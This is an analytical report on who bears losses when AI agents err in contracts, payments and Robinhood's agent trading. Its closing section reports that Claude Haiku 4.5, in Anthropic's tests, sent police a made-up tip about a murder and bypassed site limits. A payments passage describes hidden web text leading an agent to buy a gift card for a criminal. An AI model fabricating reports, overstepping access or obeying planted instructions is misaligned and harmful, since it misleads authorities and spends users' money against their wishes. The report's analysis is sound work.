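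Some of those who worked on the Model Law thought article 8 was unnecessary and possibly harmful. They believed that existing law could already deal with unexpected results, and that a new provision might disturb basic concepts of national law and established trade practice. UNCITRAL also acknowledges as a drawback that article 8 applies only to automated contracts. If Anna, the manufacturer's human buyer, typed 10,000 instead of 100 in an e-mail to the supplier, the ordinary law of mistake would apply. If the program made the same error, article 8 would apply as well. The supplier would receive the same order either way, and it is hard to see why its rights should depend on whether a person or a program made the error.

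Supporters of special rules can point to *Quoine*, where the law of mistake did not help the two buyers. National laws also differ. Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that these differences hamper the use of AI in cross-border supply chains, because a firm needs to know that its system's declarations are valid in each country it trades with.

The case for article 8 seems to depend on a state's existing law. It would change little in most of the United States, where courts already ask whether the other side had reason to know of a mistake, though it might help a firm that a court would otherwise require to bear the risk. In Singapore it could reverse the result of a case like *Quoine*, at least on an exchange whose terms don't make trades final. Articles 5 and 7 are much easier to support everywhere, because they mostly confirm what judges have already decided and spare each country from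 litigating the same basic points.

No state appears to have enacted the Model Law. The status overview that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on September 1 has no column for it. Some states may have enacted it without telling UNCITRAL, which invites reports but doesn't require them. Few states would normally have enacted a model law that is only two years old. Over 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. In September 2025 the Commonwealth adopted its own model law to help its members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the Model Law. Canada, a Commonwealth member, has adopted none of UNCITRAL's model laws on electronic commerce since the 1996 one.

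## Payments: the customer's duty to report and the bank's duty to check

Almost every agent that buys something needs a bank to move the money, and the bank can't study each payment. Under US law, the bank checks that an instruction is genuine, usually with software, and the customer reviews the record later and reports anything wrong. The consequences of neglecting either duty depend on whether the money left by check, by business transfer or from a consumer's account.

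### Forged checks and the monthly statement

For checks, the customer's duty to report comes from section 4-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that the states have enacted with small variations. New Mexico's version, *Customer's duty to discover and report unauthorized signature or alteration* (New Mexico Statutes, 2018), requires customers to examine their statements with reasonable promptness and promptly notify the bank of any forged signature or altered check they should have found.

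Suppose the box manufacturer's bookkeeper forges a $1,000 check every week from January 1. The bank sends a statement on January 31, but the firm doesn't report the forgeries until June 30. A bank normally bears the loss on a forged check, because its customer never ordered the payment. But if the firm doesn't report the forgeries within a reasonable time after the first statement, at most 30 days, it loses its claim for checks by the same forger that the bank pays after that time. If a court allows the full 30 days, the bank bears the loss on the nine checks it paid by March 2, and the firm bears the loss on the 17 paid afterwards. The firm would also lose its claim for the first nine if the bank proved that the delay had cost the bank money, perhaps because the bookkeeper had spent everything before the firm reported the forgeries.

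If the firm proves that the bank was also careless and that this contributed substantially to the loss, the firm and the bank share the loss. A court that held the bank 40 percent responsible would make it pay $6,800 of the $17,000. But a bank isn't careless merely because nobody looked at the signatures. Under the official comments, automated processing is acceptable if the procedure is reasonable and comparable banks in the area commonly use it. After a year, the firm loses its claim, no matter how careless the bank was.

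In *Associated Home & RV Sales v. Bank of Belen*, a New Mexico appeal from 2013, an employee who helped with a firm's bookkeeping forged 211 checks over 18 months. The bank gave the forger the monthly statements, which included copies of the checks, and the firm's senior officers missed the fraud when they looked at them afterwards. The judges barred claims for the forgeries that the firm had reported more than a year late. For the rest, they let the firm try to prove that the bank had been careless, since there was evidence that it had cashed checks above its tellers' limits without a supervisor's approval.

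Section 4-406 won't help a firm that only regrets what its purchasing program bought, because the purchases involved no forgery. But a manufacturer that lets the same program pay its bills and reconcile its statements repeats the mistake of the firm in the New Mexico case.

### Business transfers and the security procedure

Article 4A of the UCC covers electronic payments by businesses. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Authorized and verified payment orders*, a payment order binds a customer who authorized it or is responsible for it under agency law. An order the customer never authorized can also be binding, but only if the bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure, such as a digital key plus a confirmation code. The procedure must be a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorized orders, and the bank must prove that it followed the procedure in good faith.

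Judges decide whether a security procedure is commercially reasonable. Under section 4A-202, they consider what the customer asked for, the usual size and frequency of its payments, what else the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. A customer that refuses a reasonable procedure because it wants a quicker one, and agrees in writing to be bound, can't later argue that the quicker one was commercially unreasonable.

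When the manufacturer's program uses the firm's own key to pay $10,000 for the boxes, the payment passes the security procedure. The procedure confirms who sent the order, which nobody disputes. A written limit, such as $5,000 for any payment to this supplier, would help the firm more. A bank that ignores such a limit can't rely on its security procedure, although it might still argue that the firm authorized the payment because the program was the firm's own tool.

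If a thief steals the key, Section 4A-203 lets the firm recover its money, even from a bank that followed the procedure, if the firm proves that the thief did not get access through anyone it had trusted with payments or from a source it controlled. Storing the key where an AI agent can read it makes this harder to prove, because the agent is another source the firm controls.

A business loses much less by reporting late here than it does with checks. Under section 4A-204, a bank that has to refund an unauthorized payment also owes interest on it. A customer that doesn't report the payment within a reasonable time, at most 90 days after the bank's notice, loses only that interest, which on $10,000 at 5 percent is about $123 for 90 days. The customer keeps its right to the refund for a year.

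### What delay costs a consumer

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, sets separate rules for debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' personal accounts. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* caps the loss at $50 for a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it, and at $500 for one who takes longer. A consumer also has 60 days after the bank sends a statement to report any unauthorized transfer it shows. The consumer's loss is not capped for transfers made after those 60 days and before the report, if the bank proves that a timely report would have prevented them.

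*Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, gives the example of a thief who takes a card on Monday. The owner knows at once but waits until Friday to report it. The owner owes $500 if the thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, but only $150 if the amounts are reversed, because no more than $50 of the loss in the first two business days counts.

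A customer's liability increases only if they report the loss late. Someone who writes the PIN on the card is careless but keeps the same protection. Economists recommend different liability rules when both sides can prevent a loss, so that a careless victim recovers less. But protecting careless customers gives banks a strong reason to detect fraud, and it avoids disputes over whether a customer hid the PIN well enough.

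### Three pairs of shoes

The caps apply only to unauthorized transfers, and a payment that an agent makes by mistake may not count as one. Suppose Ben gives a shopping agent his debit card details and tells it to buy shoes for under $100. It buys three pairs at $90 each, and the shop charges him $270.

CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define an unauthorized transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiated without actual authority and that gave the consumer no benefit. Ben has difficulty meeting each part of this definition. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a person as a natural person or an organization, and software is neither. If the agent is only a tool, as in agency law, Ben initiated the payment himself. If the company that runs the agent initiated it, Ben can argue that the company had authority to buy one pair, not three. But he has received the shoes, which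 are arguably a benefit unless he returns them.

Even if Ben wins all these points, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the card or code to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells dispute software to merchants, explains that the official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker. If that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable.

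Ben therefore probably pays the $270 whether or not software counts as a person. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, treats disputes like this between users and their banks as largely settled in the banks' favor. But the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, treats the exception as an open question for AI agents.

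Regulation E also requires banks to correct an "incorrect" transfer. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) mentions this category and raises the case of an agent that uses a debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets. The category seems unlikely to help the customer, because the bank moved exactly the amount the restaurant requested.

The answer changes with the type of card and with what Ben has told his bank:

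| What happens | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys three pairs | Ben probably pays | Probably authorized, but Ben may be able to reject the extra pairs and dispute the charge |
| A thief steals the card details from the agent's provider | Unauthorized, so the caps apply | Unauthorized, so Ben owes at most $50 |
| Ben tells only the provider to stop, and the agent buys another pair | Ben probably pays | Unclear, because the agent may still have apparent authority |
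| Ben tells the bank to refuse the agent's payments, and the agent buys another pair | Unauthorized | Probably unauthorized |

Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which treats a payment as authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This test is broader than the one for debit cards, so Ben is even less likely to show that the purchase was unauthorized. But Goodwin points out that a credit card customer can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, so Ben would have to refuse the extra pairs. If he succeeds, the shop will usually bear the loss.

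Theft from the provider is an easier case. The CFPB gives the example of a consumer who shares account details with a merchant and a hacker who then steals them from the merchant. The hacker's payments are unauthorized, and the same should hold if the hacker breaks into an agent provider's computers. A consumer who gives card details to a fake shopping agent hasn't "furnished" them as the exception uses the word either, because the criminal obtained them by fraud.

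An attack that takes control of the agent is harder to classify. A web page could contain hidden text that leads Ben's agent to buy a gift card for a criminal. Ben gave the agent his card, but the criminal chose the purchase. In the closest official example, a thief hacks into a phone and pays with its mobile wallet, and the payment counts as unauthorized. A bank could reply that this criminal never had access to the card and only misled an agent that did. The Consumer Bankers Association lists compromised agents among the issues that the rules leave open.

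Withdrawing permission works only if Ben tells the bank. If he runs the agent on his own laptop, he has no company to name in the notice. The case could then depend on the definition of a person, because the bank could argue that Ben was still making the payments himself. The bank may also be unable to tell the agent's payments from his if both use the same card number. A separate card for the agent would solve both problems, since Ben could cancel it.

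### What a signed mandate proves

Ben's dispute is hard to resolve partly because the bank has no record of what he told the agent. Several payment systems now create such a record. The main example is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and gave in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure sign-in.

AP2 records permission in mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user allows. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes an intent mandate, which contains the consumer's conditions, and a cart mandate, which contains the details of a particular purchase. A consumer who is present can approve the cart, while one who will be absent signs the conditions in advance and the agent has to find a purchase that meets them. According to Chargeflow, AP2 now uses checkout and payment mandates,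 and a newer version supports payments made while the user is absent.

Ben might approve a mandate to buy one pair of running shoes by Friday for no more than $100 in total. His phone signs the mandate with a secret key. When the agent fills a cart, software can compare it with the mandate. Three pairs for $270 would fail on both number and price, and the purchase would stop before any money moved.

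A valid signature shows that someone with Ben's key approved these exact words and that nobody has changed them since, which is useful against an attacker who tries to alter the instructions on their way to the shop. The signature doesn't show that Ben read the mandate, that he was holding the phone, or that the words express what he wanted. If the mandate had just repeated his instruction to buy shoes for under $100, the software might have accepted three pairs at $90 each, and his signature would then be evidence against him.

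The record also leaves out the agent's reasoning. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is allowed to spend up to $500 with travel merchants and books the wrong flight. The card was valid, the agent stayed within the limit and the airline did nothing wrong, so the payment records would show no error. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* recommends logs of what an agent decided, when and why. Such a log could show that the agent interpreted "under $100" as a limit on each pair, but someone would still have to decide whether that interpretation was reasonable.

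A mandate works as a pre-set limit only if someone compares it with the purchase before payment, which the bank often can't do. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), about a November 2026 banking conference, notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. Mastercard and Google have developed Verifiable Intent, a system that could help by linking the user's identity, instructions and purchase in one record. It can show each party only part of the data.

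Some agents still need approval for each purchase. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for some of its US subscribers on November 13, 2026, and Chargeflow reports that users must confirm every payment with a biometric check such as a face scan. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases but has given no date. Until then, users can stop a purchase they don't want if they review it before confirming.

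### Who pays under the card networks' rules

When a cardholder disputes a charge, the card network's rules determine whether the bank can take the money back from the merchant, a process called a chargeback. The networks also promise cardholders more than the law requires. The major ones, for example, waive even the $50 that a cardholder can legally owe for unauthorized payments. But this promise, too, applies only if the payment was unauthorized.

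Visa released its framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Chargeflow reports that the October 24 edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for any action an agent's provider takes. The provider must verify the cardholder's identity, get their consent, put an expiration date on their instructions, and use only the criteria the cardholder sets. It must also keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a provider, but the rules add no dispute procedure for agents' purchases.

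If the agent buys three pairs with a Visa card, its provider may have broken Visa's rule on following the cardholder's criteria, but Ben still owes the money. He would have to claim it back from the provider, whose terms of service may disclaim responsibility. The rule leaves him his ordinary grounds for a dispute, such as shoes that never arrive, and it can't reduce his rights under federal law. According to the CFPB, a bank's duties under Regulation E stay the same even if a network's rules are less protective. Ben therefore doesn't owe the whole bill if a thief steals his card details from the provider and uses them.

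American Express, by contrast, has committed to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*. Mastercard requires clear user intent, secure credentials and an agent that others can verify, but Chargeflow found nothing in Mastercard's published principles about who is liable. Ben could thus lose $270 with one card and nothing with another for the same mistake. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Worldpay, which processes payments for merchants, considers the division of liability between merchant, bank and agent platform largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond plain fraud.

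### Who should pay for the agent's mistake

The argument for protecting consumers is that they are unlikely to recover the money themselves. Participants in the symposium behind the Consumer Bankers Association's white paper doubted that many people would sue over small losses, especially where the provider's terms require arbitration. They also worried that agents might favor merchants who pay the developer, or choose cheaper payment systems without the card networks' protections. The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America attended, but the paper doesn't attribute remarks to anyone. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants faster adoption, has asked the CFPB to update Regulation E so that consumers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected.

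Banks expect customers to come to them when an agent goes wrong, even though the bank neither built nor chose it. They also point out that regulators regularly examine banks and require them to test their models, while most AI developers face neither. The Consumer Bankers Association nevertheless suggests private rules for developers, merchants and banks, similar to the card networks' rules, rather than immediate new regulation. Goodwin notes that individual banks can also protect themselves by restricting or forbidding the use of their cards with agents.

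Merchants object that they may have to refund orders they filled correctly. They also have trouble telling good orders from bad, because their fraud software was trained on how people browse and buy. Chargebacks911, which sells dispute services to merchants and banks, recommends recording what the agent may do when the user grants permission, instead of reconstructing it after a complaint. The advice is sound, though the company has a commercial interest in it. A shop that can produce a mandate for three pairs should win a dispute over that order.

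None of these parties is well placed to prevent the mistake. The bank sees a $270 payment to a shoe shop, and the shop sees an order for three pairs but may not see Ben's instruction. The provider has both the instruction and the order, and can correct a fault for all its customers at once. PYMNTS reports that an enforcement attorney from New York made a similar case at the November conference, arguing that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

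That rule seems right for purchases that break the signed conditions. But the provider usually designs the form in which users state those conditions, and the vaguer the form, the fewer purchases will break them. A law or network rule could require gaps to be filled in the consumer's favor, so that "shoes" means one pair and a price limit applies to the total. Small providers might also be unable to cover consumers' losses. One participant in the bankers' symposium proposed state licenses, which could require providers to post a bond for those losses. Others replied that licensing would burden startups. Money transmitters, which need similar licenses, can spend more than $1 million and two years obtaining them in 49 states.

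Regulators have offered little guidance. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that it was too early for new laws on agents, but warned companies not to use agents to shield themselves from blame. The same month, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller named liability as one of the open problems in shopping by AI agents.

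In the UK, a payment is authorized if the payer consented in the way they had agreed with their payment provider. The provider usually bears the loss on an unauthorized payment unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. An agent can act within the payer's consent, so the difficulty, as in the US, is deciding whether a particular purchase did. In July, the Treasury asked whether the rules on consent and liability need to change for agents. Its consultation closed on October 6, and it had not published a response by mid-November.

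The European Commission proposed more specific rules on November 11, 2026, in its draft Digital Fairness Act. Consumers could choose whether an agent must ask before every purchase, only before some, or never, and could change the setting at any time. Whatever the setting, a provider that gets paid for proposing a purchase would have to disclose this and obtain the consumer's confirmation. Fines could reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law takes effect. If Ben chose to be asked only before some purchases, he could require approval for anything over $100. The order for three pairs would then need his approval, provided the limit applied to the total.

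## Robinhood's accounts for AI trading agents

Since May 27, 2026, the trading app Robinhood has let customers give an AI agent its own account and choose whether it must ask before trading. The European Commission proposes much the same choice for shoppers. Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for watching the agent. But every order passes through Robinhood before it reaches the market, while a customer who doesn't approve trades learns of them only afterwards.

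### The account, the card and the company's own agents

In May, customers had to bring their own agent and connect it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links AI agents to other companies' services (Robinhood, 2026). ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are among the products that work with it. The agent can trade only with money the customer moves into a separate account. The app sends a notice whenever the agent trades, and the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, agents could at first place only "long" share orders, so they couldn't bet on falling prices.

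Robinhood launched a credit card for agents the same day. The agent gets a virtual card with its own spending limit, and the customer can delete it without affecting the main card. Ben had no separate card for his agent, but even one with a $300 limit would have let it buy three pairs of shoes.

On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced its own agents, which customers set up inside the app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the user picked a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gave it instructions in plain English. Users can also limit how much the agent trades at a time.

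| | Outside agent that trades | Outside agent with a card | Robinhood's own agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | Balance of the separate account | Limit on the virtual card | Balance of the separate account |
| Approval of each action | Depends on what the customer tells the agent | Only if the customer opts in | On by default, but the customer can switch it off |

With an outside agent, approval depends largely on the agent. Robinhood gives it one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. The tool descriptions don't require the agent to simulate an order before placing it. A customer who wants to approve each trade has to tell the agent to ask, and then trust it to do so. For Robinhood's own agents, approval is a setting in the app, so the company's software can presumably hold an order even if the model doesn't ask.

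### How much money the agents handle

The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts in early July, when Robinhood had 27.7 million customers. By September 29, the company counted over 150,000 customers with such accounts, or about half a percent of the total. On October 27, Robinhood's chief executive said the accounts held more than $250 million, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call. That averages about $1,700 per customer, or less if many more people signed up in October.

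Roberts also reports that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. According to Robinhood's announcement, this is how often agents use its tools, which include looking up a price or a balance. That is about 200 uses a day per customer. An agent that checks one price every minute while the market is open would use them 390 times a day, so the figure is consistent with very little trading.

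Robinhood's monthly figures don't separate agents' trades from people's, but the balances in agents' accounts allow a rough upper limit. Robinhood (2026) reported $325 billion of share trading over 22 trading days in October. If agents had traded an amount equal to their whole $250 million balance every day, their trades would have totaled $5.5 billion, or 1.7 percent of all share trading on Robinhood that month. The actual percentage was probably far smaller.

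### What the terms ask of the customer

Robinhood's terms state that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the AI agents. Customers must review their account activity, monitor their positions and make sure the agent is working as intended. They also assume all the risk of the orders the agent places.

Robinhood can reasonably ask customers to review activity, much as a bank asks customers to check their statements. Making sure that the agent works as intended is much harder. Robinhood also warns in its terms that agents can misinterpret instructions and behave unexpectedly, and a customer can guard against this only by wording instructions carefully and keeping deposits small.

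The advertising also makes the customer's job sound easier than the terms do. Robinhood is planning a feature called Loops, which will let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock and look for opportunities while the customer sleeps. A sleeping customer can't monitor the agent, and if approval is on, an overnight order would presumably have to wait until morning, so the feature will be most useful to people who have switched approval off.

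According to Robinhood's May announcement, if a trade looks wrong, its support staff can review what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. Staff can review these records after a complaint without having monitored the agent live. It is less clear how they could know what a customer asked an outside agent, since that conversation takes place on the AI provider's service. Robinhood would normally see only the requests that the agent sent to its tools.

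The separate account protects money better than it protects information. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can trade in only one of the customer's Robinhood accounts but can read the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all of them. Once the data reaches the AI provider, that provider's terms apply. A customer who deposits $500 to try out an agent may give it access to the records of a $200,000 portfolio in another Robinhood account.

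### What a customer can do with a notice

Suppose Clara puts $2,000 in an agent's account and gives the agent one of Robinhood's sample instructions, to buy $100 of a stock called ROAR every time the price falls by 2 percent or more in a day. She changes the settings so that the agent can trade without her approval. At 10:00 one morning ROAR is down 2.5 percent, and it stays there. Clara meant the agent to buy once, but it checks the price every minute and buys another $100 each time because the price is still down.

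The first notice looks fine, and the one at 10:01 is the first sign of trouble. If Clara first looks at her phone just after 10:15, the agent will already have bought $1,600 of ROAR, $1,500 more than she wanted. She can disconnect it and cancel any orders still waiting. She can't cancel the 16 purchases, because other people have already sold her the shares. She can only sell the surplus at the current price. If that price has dropped 3 percent since the agent bought, she loses $45.

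If she doesn't check until lunchtime, the agent will have spent the whole $2,000 by 10:19, and the same fall in price would cost her $57. Robinhood's warning that agents may be hard to stop in real time is consistent with its promise that customers can disconnect them at any moment, because disconnecting an agent only prevents later trades, and an agent this fast may already have made all its trades.

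The button has one advantage over what Knight Capital's staff had in 2012, because Clara can use it without first finding out what went wrong. She also loses much less than the sum the agent misspent, because she owns shares worth nearly what she paid for them. She could lose much more of that sum on options, which can become worthless within days. Robinhood planned from the start to extend agent trading to options, and it warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the customer invested. If the agent used those strategies or traded with borrowed money, Clara's loss could exceed the account's balance.

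Notices are also a poor way to catch slow losses. Suppose an agent buys and sells the whole $2,000 a hundred times in a year and loses 0.1 percent each time on the gap between buying and selling prices. Each round trip costs about $2, which looks harmless, but all hundred cost about $190. Clara would find this loss only by comparing the balance with what she would have had if the agent had done nothing.

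Approving each trade is worth Clara's time only if the trades are large enough. Suppose each approval takes her 30 seconds, she values her time at $20 an hour, one trade in 100 is wrong, she catches 90 percent of the wrong ones, and a wrong trade costs 5 percent of its size. Approval then saves more than it costs only for trades above about $370. For $100 trades it loses money, and she will probably start approving them without reading them. She would do better to check once, before the agent starts, that it understands her instruction, by asking how many times it would buy if ROAR stayed down all day.

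### Which duties stay with the broker

Robinhood and Clara can agree on who bears the loss when her agent makes a bad decision, but their agreement can't remove Robinhood's duties as a broker. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any contract term that binds someone to waive compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules or the rules of a self-regulatory organization such as FINRA.

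The two kinds of responsibility often apply to the same order. Suppose that Clara's agent has a worse morning and sends these orders:

| Order | What falls on Clara | What Robinhood must do |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 a.m.: $100 of ROAR, as she wanted | The risk that the price falls | Look for the best price and keep a record |
| 10:01 a.m.: another $100, because the agent misread her | The loss, under the terms | Block the order if it looks like a duplicate, which a small order a minute later may not |
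| 10:02 a.m.: $100,000 instead of $100 | Nothing, because the order should not go out | Reject it, because the account can't pay for it |
| 3:00 a.m. the next day: $100 at 8 percent above the last price, because few people are selling | The cost of trading at that hour | Look for the best price available then, and block the order if the price is clearly out of line |
| 9:30 a.m.: another $100, after she has disconnected the agent | Probably nothing, if she can prove the time | Act only on orders she has authorized |

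It is unclear whether Robinhood's terms cover the loss from the last order. Robinhood disclaims losses from "agent-generated decisions", but this loss comes from a button that didn't work. Under a broader clause, Clara assumes all risk for her agent's orders. She could reply that the agent was no longer hers because she had withdrawn its authority.

The automatic limits in the market access rule apply only to orders that go to an exchange or a similar trading venue, so they also cover less than the table suggests. If Robinhood sends Clara's order to a wholesaler that fills it from its own inventory, that rule may not apply, though the duty of best execution does. Robinhood would still have reason to reject a $100,000 order from an account with $2,000, since it might otherwise have to pay.

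A broker's duties mostly concern orders rather than the person or program that decides to place them. Similarly, US rules require a bank to check a hedge fund's orders but not to supervise the fund's algorithm. Robinhood's statement that it doesn't supervise or audit outside agents is probably accurate and lawful, as long as nobody takes it to mean that Robinhood doesn't check the agents' orders.

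### Whether Robinhood's own agents give advice

The SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade or a strategy. The rule doesn't apply when customers decide for themselves. Robinhood classes the agent's account as self-directed and tells customers that all the investment decisions are theirs. Roberts reports that the company doesn't consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and that it compares acting on an agent's suggestion to acting on one from the internet or a friend.

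The comparison is convincing for an outside agent, because Clara chose the agent and wrote its instructions, and Robinhood had no part in what it told her. It is less convincing for the agents inside the app. Robinhood selects the models customers can choose from, connects them to market data and the customer's portfolio, and advertises that they can build strategies and trade on them. Yet Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the product page for these agents, carries the same disclaimer about "third-party AI agents" as the May announcement. The models come from other companies, but a customer who sets one up in a few taps may well think of it as Robinhood's.

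Robinhood could answer that it doesn't write the model's replies and that the customer asks the questions. That answer may be enough under the present rule. But Clara would then get suggestions tailored to her portfolio from a system that two companies helped provide, and neither accepts an adviser's duties toward her.

### FINRA's warnings and the letter to the SEC

FINRA's 2026 oversight report lists AI agents as a new area of risk. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, FINRA is concerned that agents may act without a person's approval, go beyond what the user intended, leak sensitive data or make decisions that are hard to follow. General-purpose agents may also lack the necessary financial knowledge, and a badly chosen reward in training could push an agent toward decisions that hurt investors. FINRA recommends that brokers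 build in safeguards, track what agents do and work out where people need to oversee them.

A broker can follow this advice fairly easily for agents it runs itself. It can record and restrict an outside agent's orders, but it can't see the agent's reasoning or change its training. FINRA's recommendations therefore apply more fully to Robinhood's September product than to the one it launched in May.

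On June 23, 2026, seven House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions and requested answers by July 31 (Foster and Sherman, 2026). The most important for Clara is the sixth, on whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's obligations, including supervision, best execution, record-keeping and privacy. The duty of best execution seems to remain, since it attaches to a customer's order however the customer arrived at it. It is less clear how Regulation Best Interest applies, because that depends on what counts as a recommendation.

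Another question in the letter is whether the SEC has required or recommended any of a list of possible safeguards. Robinhood already has several, including a cap on funding, a log of trades and a way to handle disputes. It does too little to restrict the model's access to customer data, given how much an agent can read. The letter also raises risks that no single customer could manage. Agents trained on similar data might all buy or sell at once, and an attacker might plant false information or hidden instructions where agents will read them.

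The SEC doesn't seem to have responded publicly by mid-August. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, found no response as of August 13 and nothing on the subject in Atkins's public statements since the deadline, though the SEC may have replied privately. In late September, Roberts still described it as unclear who would be liable if an agent's trading went wrong. By then, Robinhood was offering agents to customers who had never set one up before.

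### Agents at other brokers

Moomoo, another trading app, introduced agent trading before Robinhood, in April 2026, and eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents through MCP. The head of Moomoo's US business expects agents to carry out about 20 percent of its trading volume by the end of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*. Moomoo has a commercial interest in this forecast, but the figure is more than ten times the highest percentage of Robinhood's stock trading that agents could plausibly have accounted for in October.

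Customers of other brokerages have also given agents riskier work than buying shares. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old with an account at Public, has an agent that looks for large options trades, scores them and buys into the best one, apparently without asking him about each purchase. He told the newspaper that his account grew from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months, and that one pair of contracts returned more than 500 percent. A strategy with such high returns can also lose the whole stake quickly. Limiting the money in the account probably protects him better than a notice would.

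Another investor, Colin Edsman, runs several Claude agents from his laptop. One scans the market, one checks his open positions each day before the close, and one writes a weekly report. This gives him a regular review he might not do himself. But the agents all run on Claude, so the one that checks his positions may overlook the same things as the one that scans the market.

### What the customer knows and what only the broker can see

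The best argument for leaving the monitoring to Clara is that only she knows what she wanted. Robinhood can't tell from the orders whether buying a falling stock 20 times in 20 minutes is a fault or part of her plan. The trader at Citigroup had the same advantage over the monitoring desks. Clara is also free to make the same 20 purchases by hand, and nobody would expect her broker to talk her out of them.

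She also chose how much to risk, and most customers seem to have chosen modest sums. Robinhood might not protect customers by refusing to serve agents, because some people would connect an agent anyway through unofficial software, which could give it free access to their whole account.

But Clara sees only one account. Suppose an update to a popular model makes the agents of 500 customers repeat purchases as hers did. Each customer gets some odd notices, and many will blame the wording of their own instructions. Robinhood could see 500 accounts buying the same way once a minute. If the error costs each customer $50, they lose $25,000 in total, while one Robinhood employee could investigate the pattern in an hour. The AI provider might notice the pattern too, but may not know which of the agents' requests became trades.

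Robinhood has less reason to monitor agents than its customers would like. It earns money when customers trade, partly from wholesalers' payments for their orders, so an agent that trades too often may bring in more revenue than one that works properly. It also sells data services for its own agents, mostly for $5 to $10 a month and in one case for $30. An account of $1,700 has to earn about 7 percent a year to cover the cost of one $10 service. If Robinhood promised to watch for runaway agents, it might be held responsible for any it missed, so it has a good commercial reason to put in writing that it doesn't monitor them.

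Without judging anyone's strategy, Robinhood could limit the number of trades an agent makes in a day by default and let customers raise the limit. With a limit of five, Clara's agent would have bought $400 more of ROAR than she wanted instead of $1,900 more, even if she had left her phone at home.

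## Websites that never agreed to deal with an agent

Robinhood has a contract with every customer who connects an agent and can check each order, but the owner of an ordinary website may have no contract with an agent's deployer and may not know that a visitor is software. In July 2026 an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and they didn't learn of it until October. In Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, by contrast, Amazon's own customers wanted the agent to use its site.

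### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about unsolved killings. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Claude's entry in the tip form, which included the claim "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and Claude left the name and contact fields blank.

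| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18, 11:27 p.m. | Claude sends the tip, and the site's e-mail system flags it as spam | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers the tip and ends the test | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| October 8 | The police meet Anthropic's representatives and find the tip in the site's records | 82 |
| October 9 | Anthropic and the police publish their accounts | 83 |

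These are the dates the police gave. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese news report, puts Anthropic's notice on October 8, after a technical review.

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic did not know about the tip for 72 of the 81 days, so faster reporting would have saved nine days at most. The objection is mostly to how Anthropic monitored its own agent.

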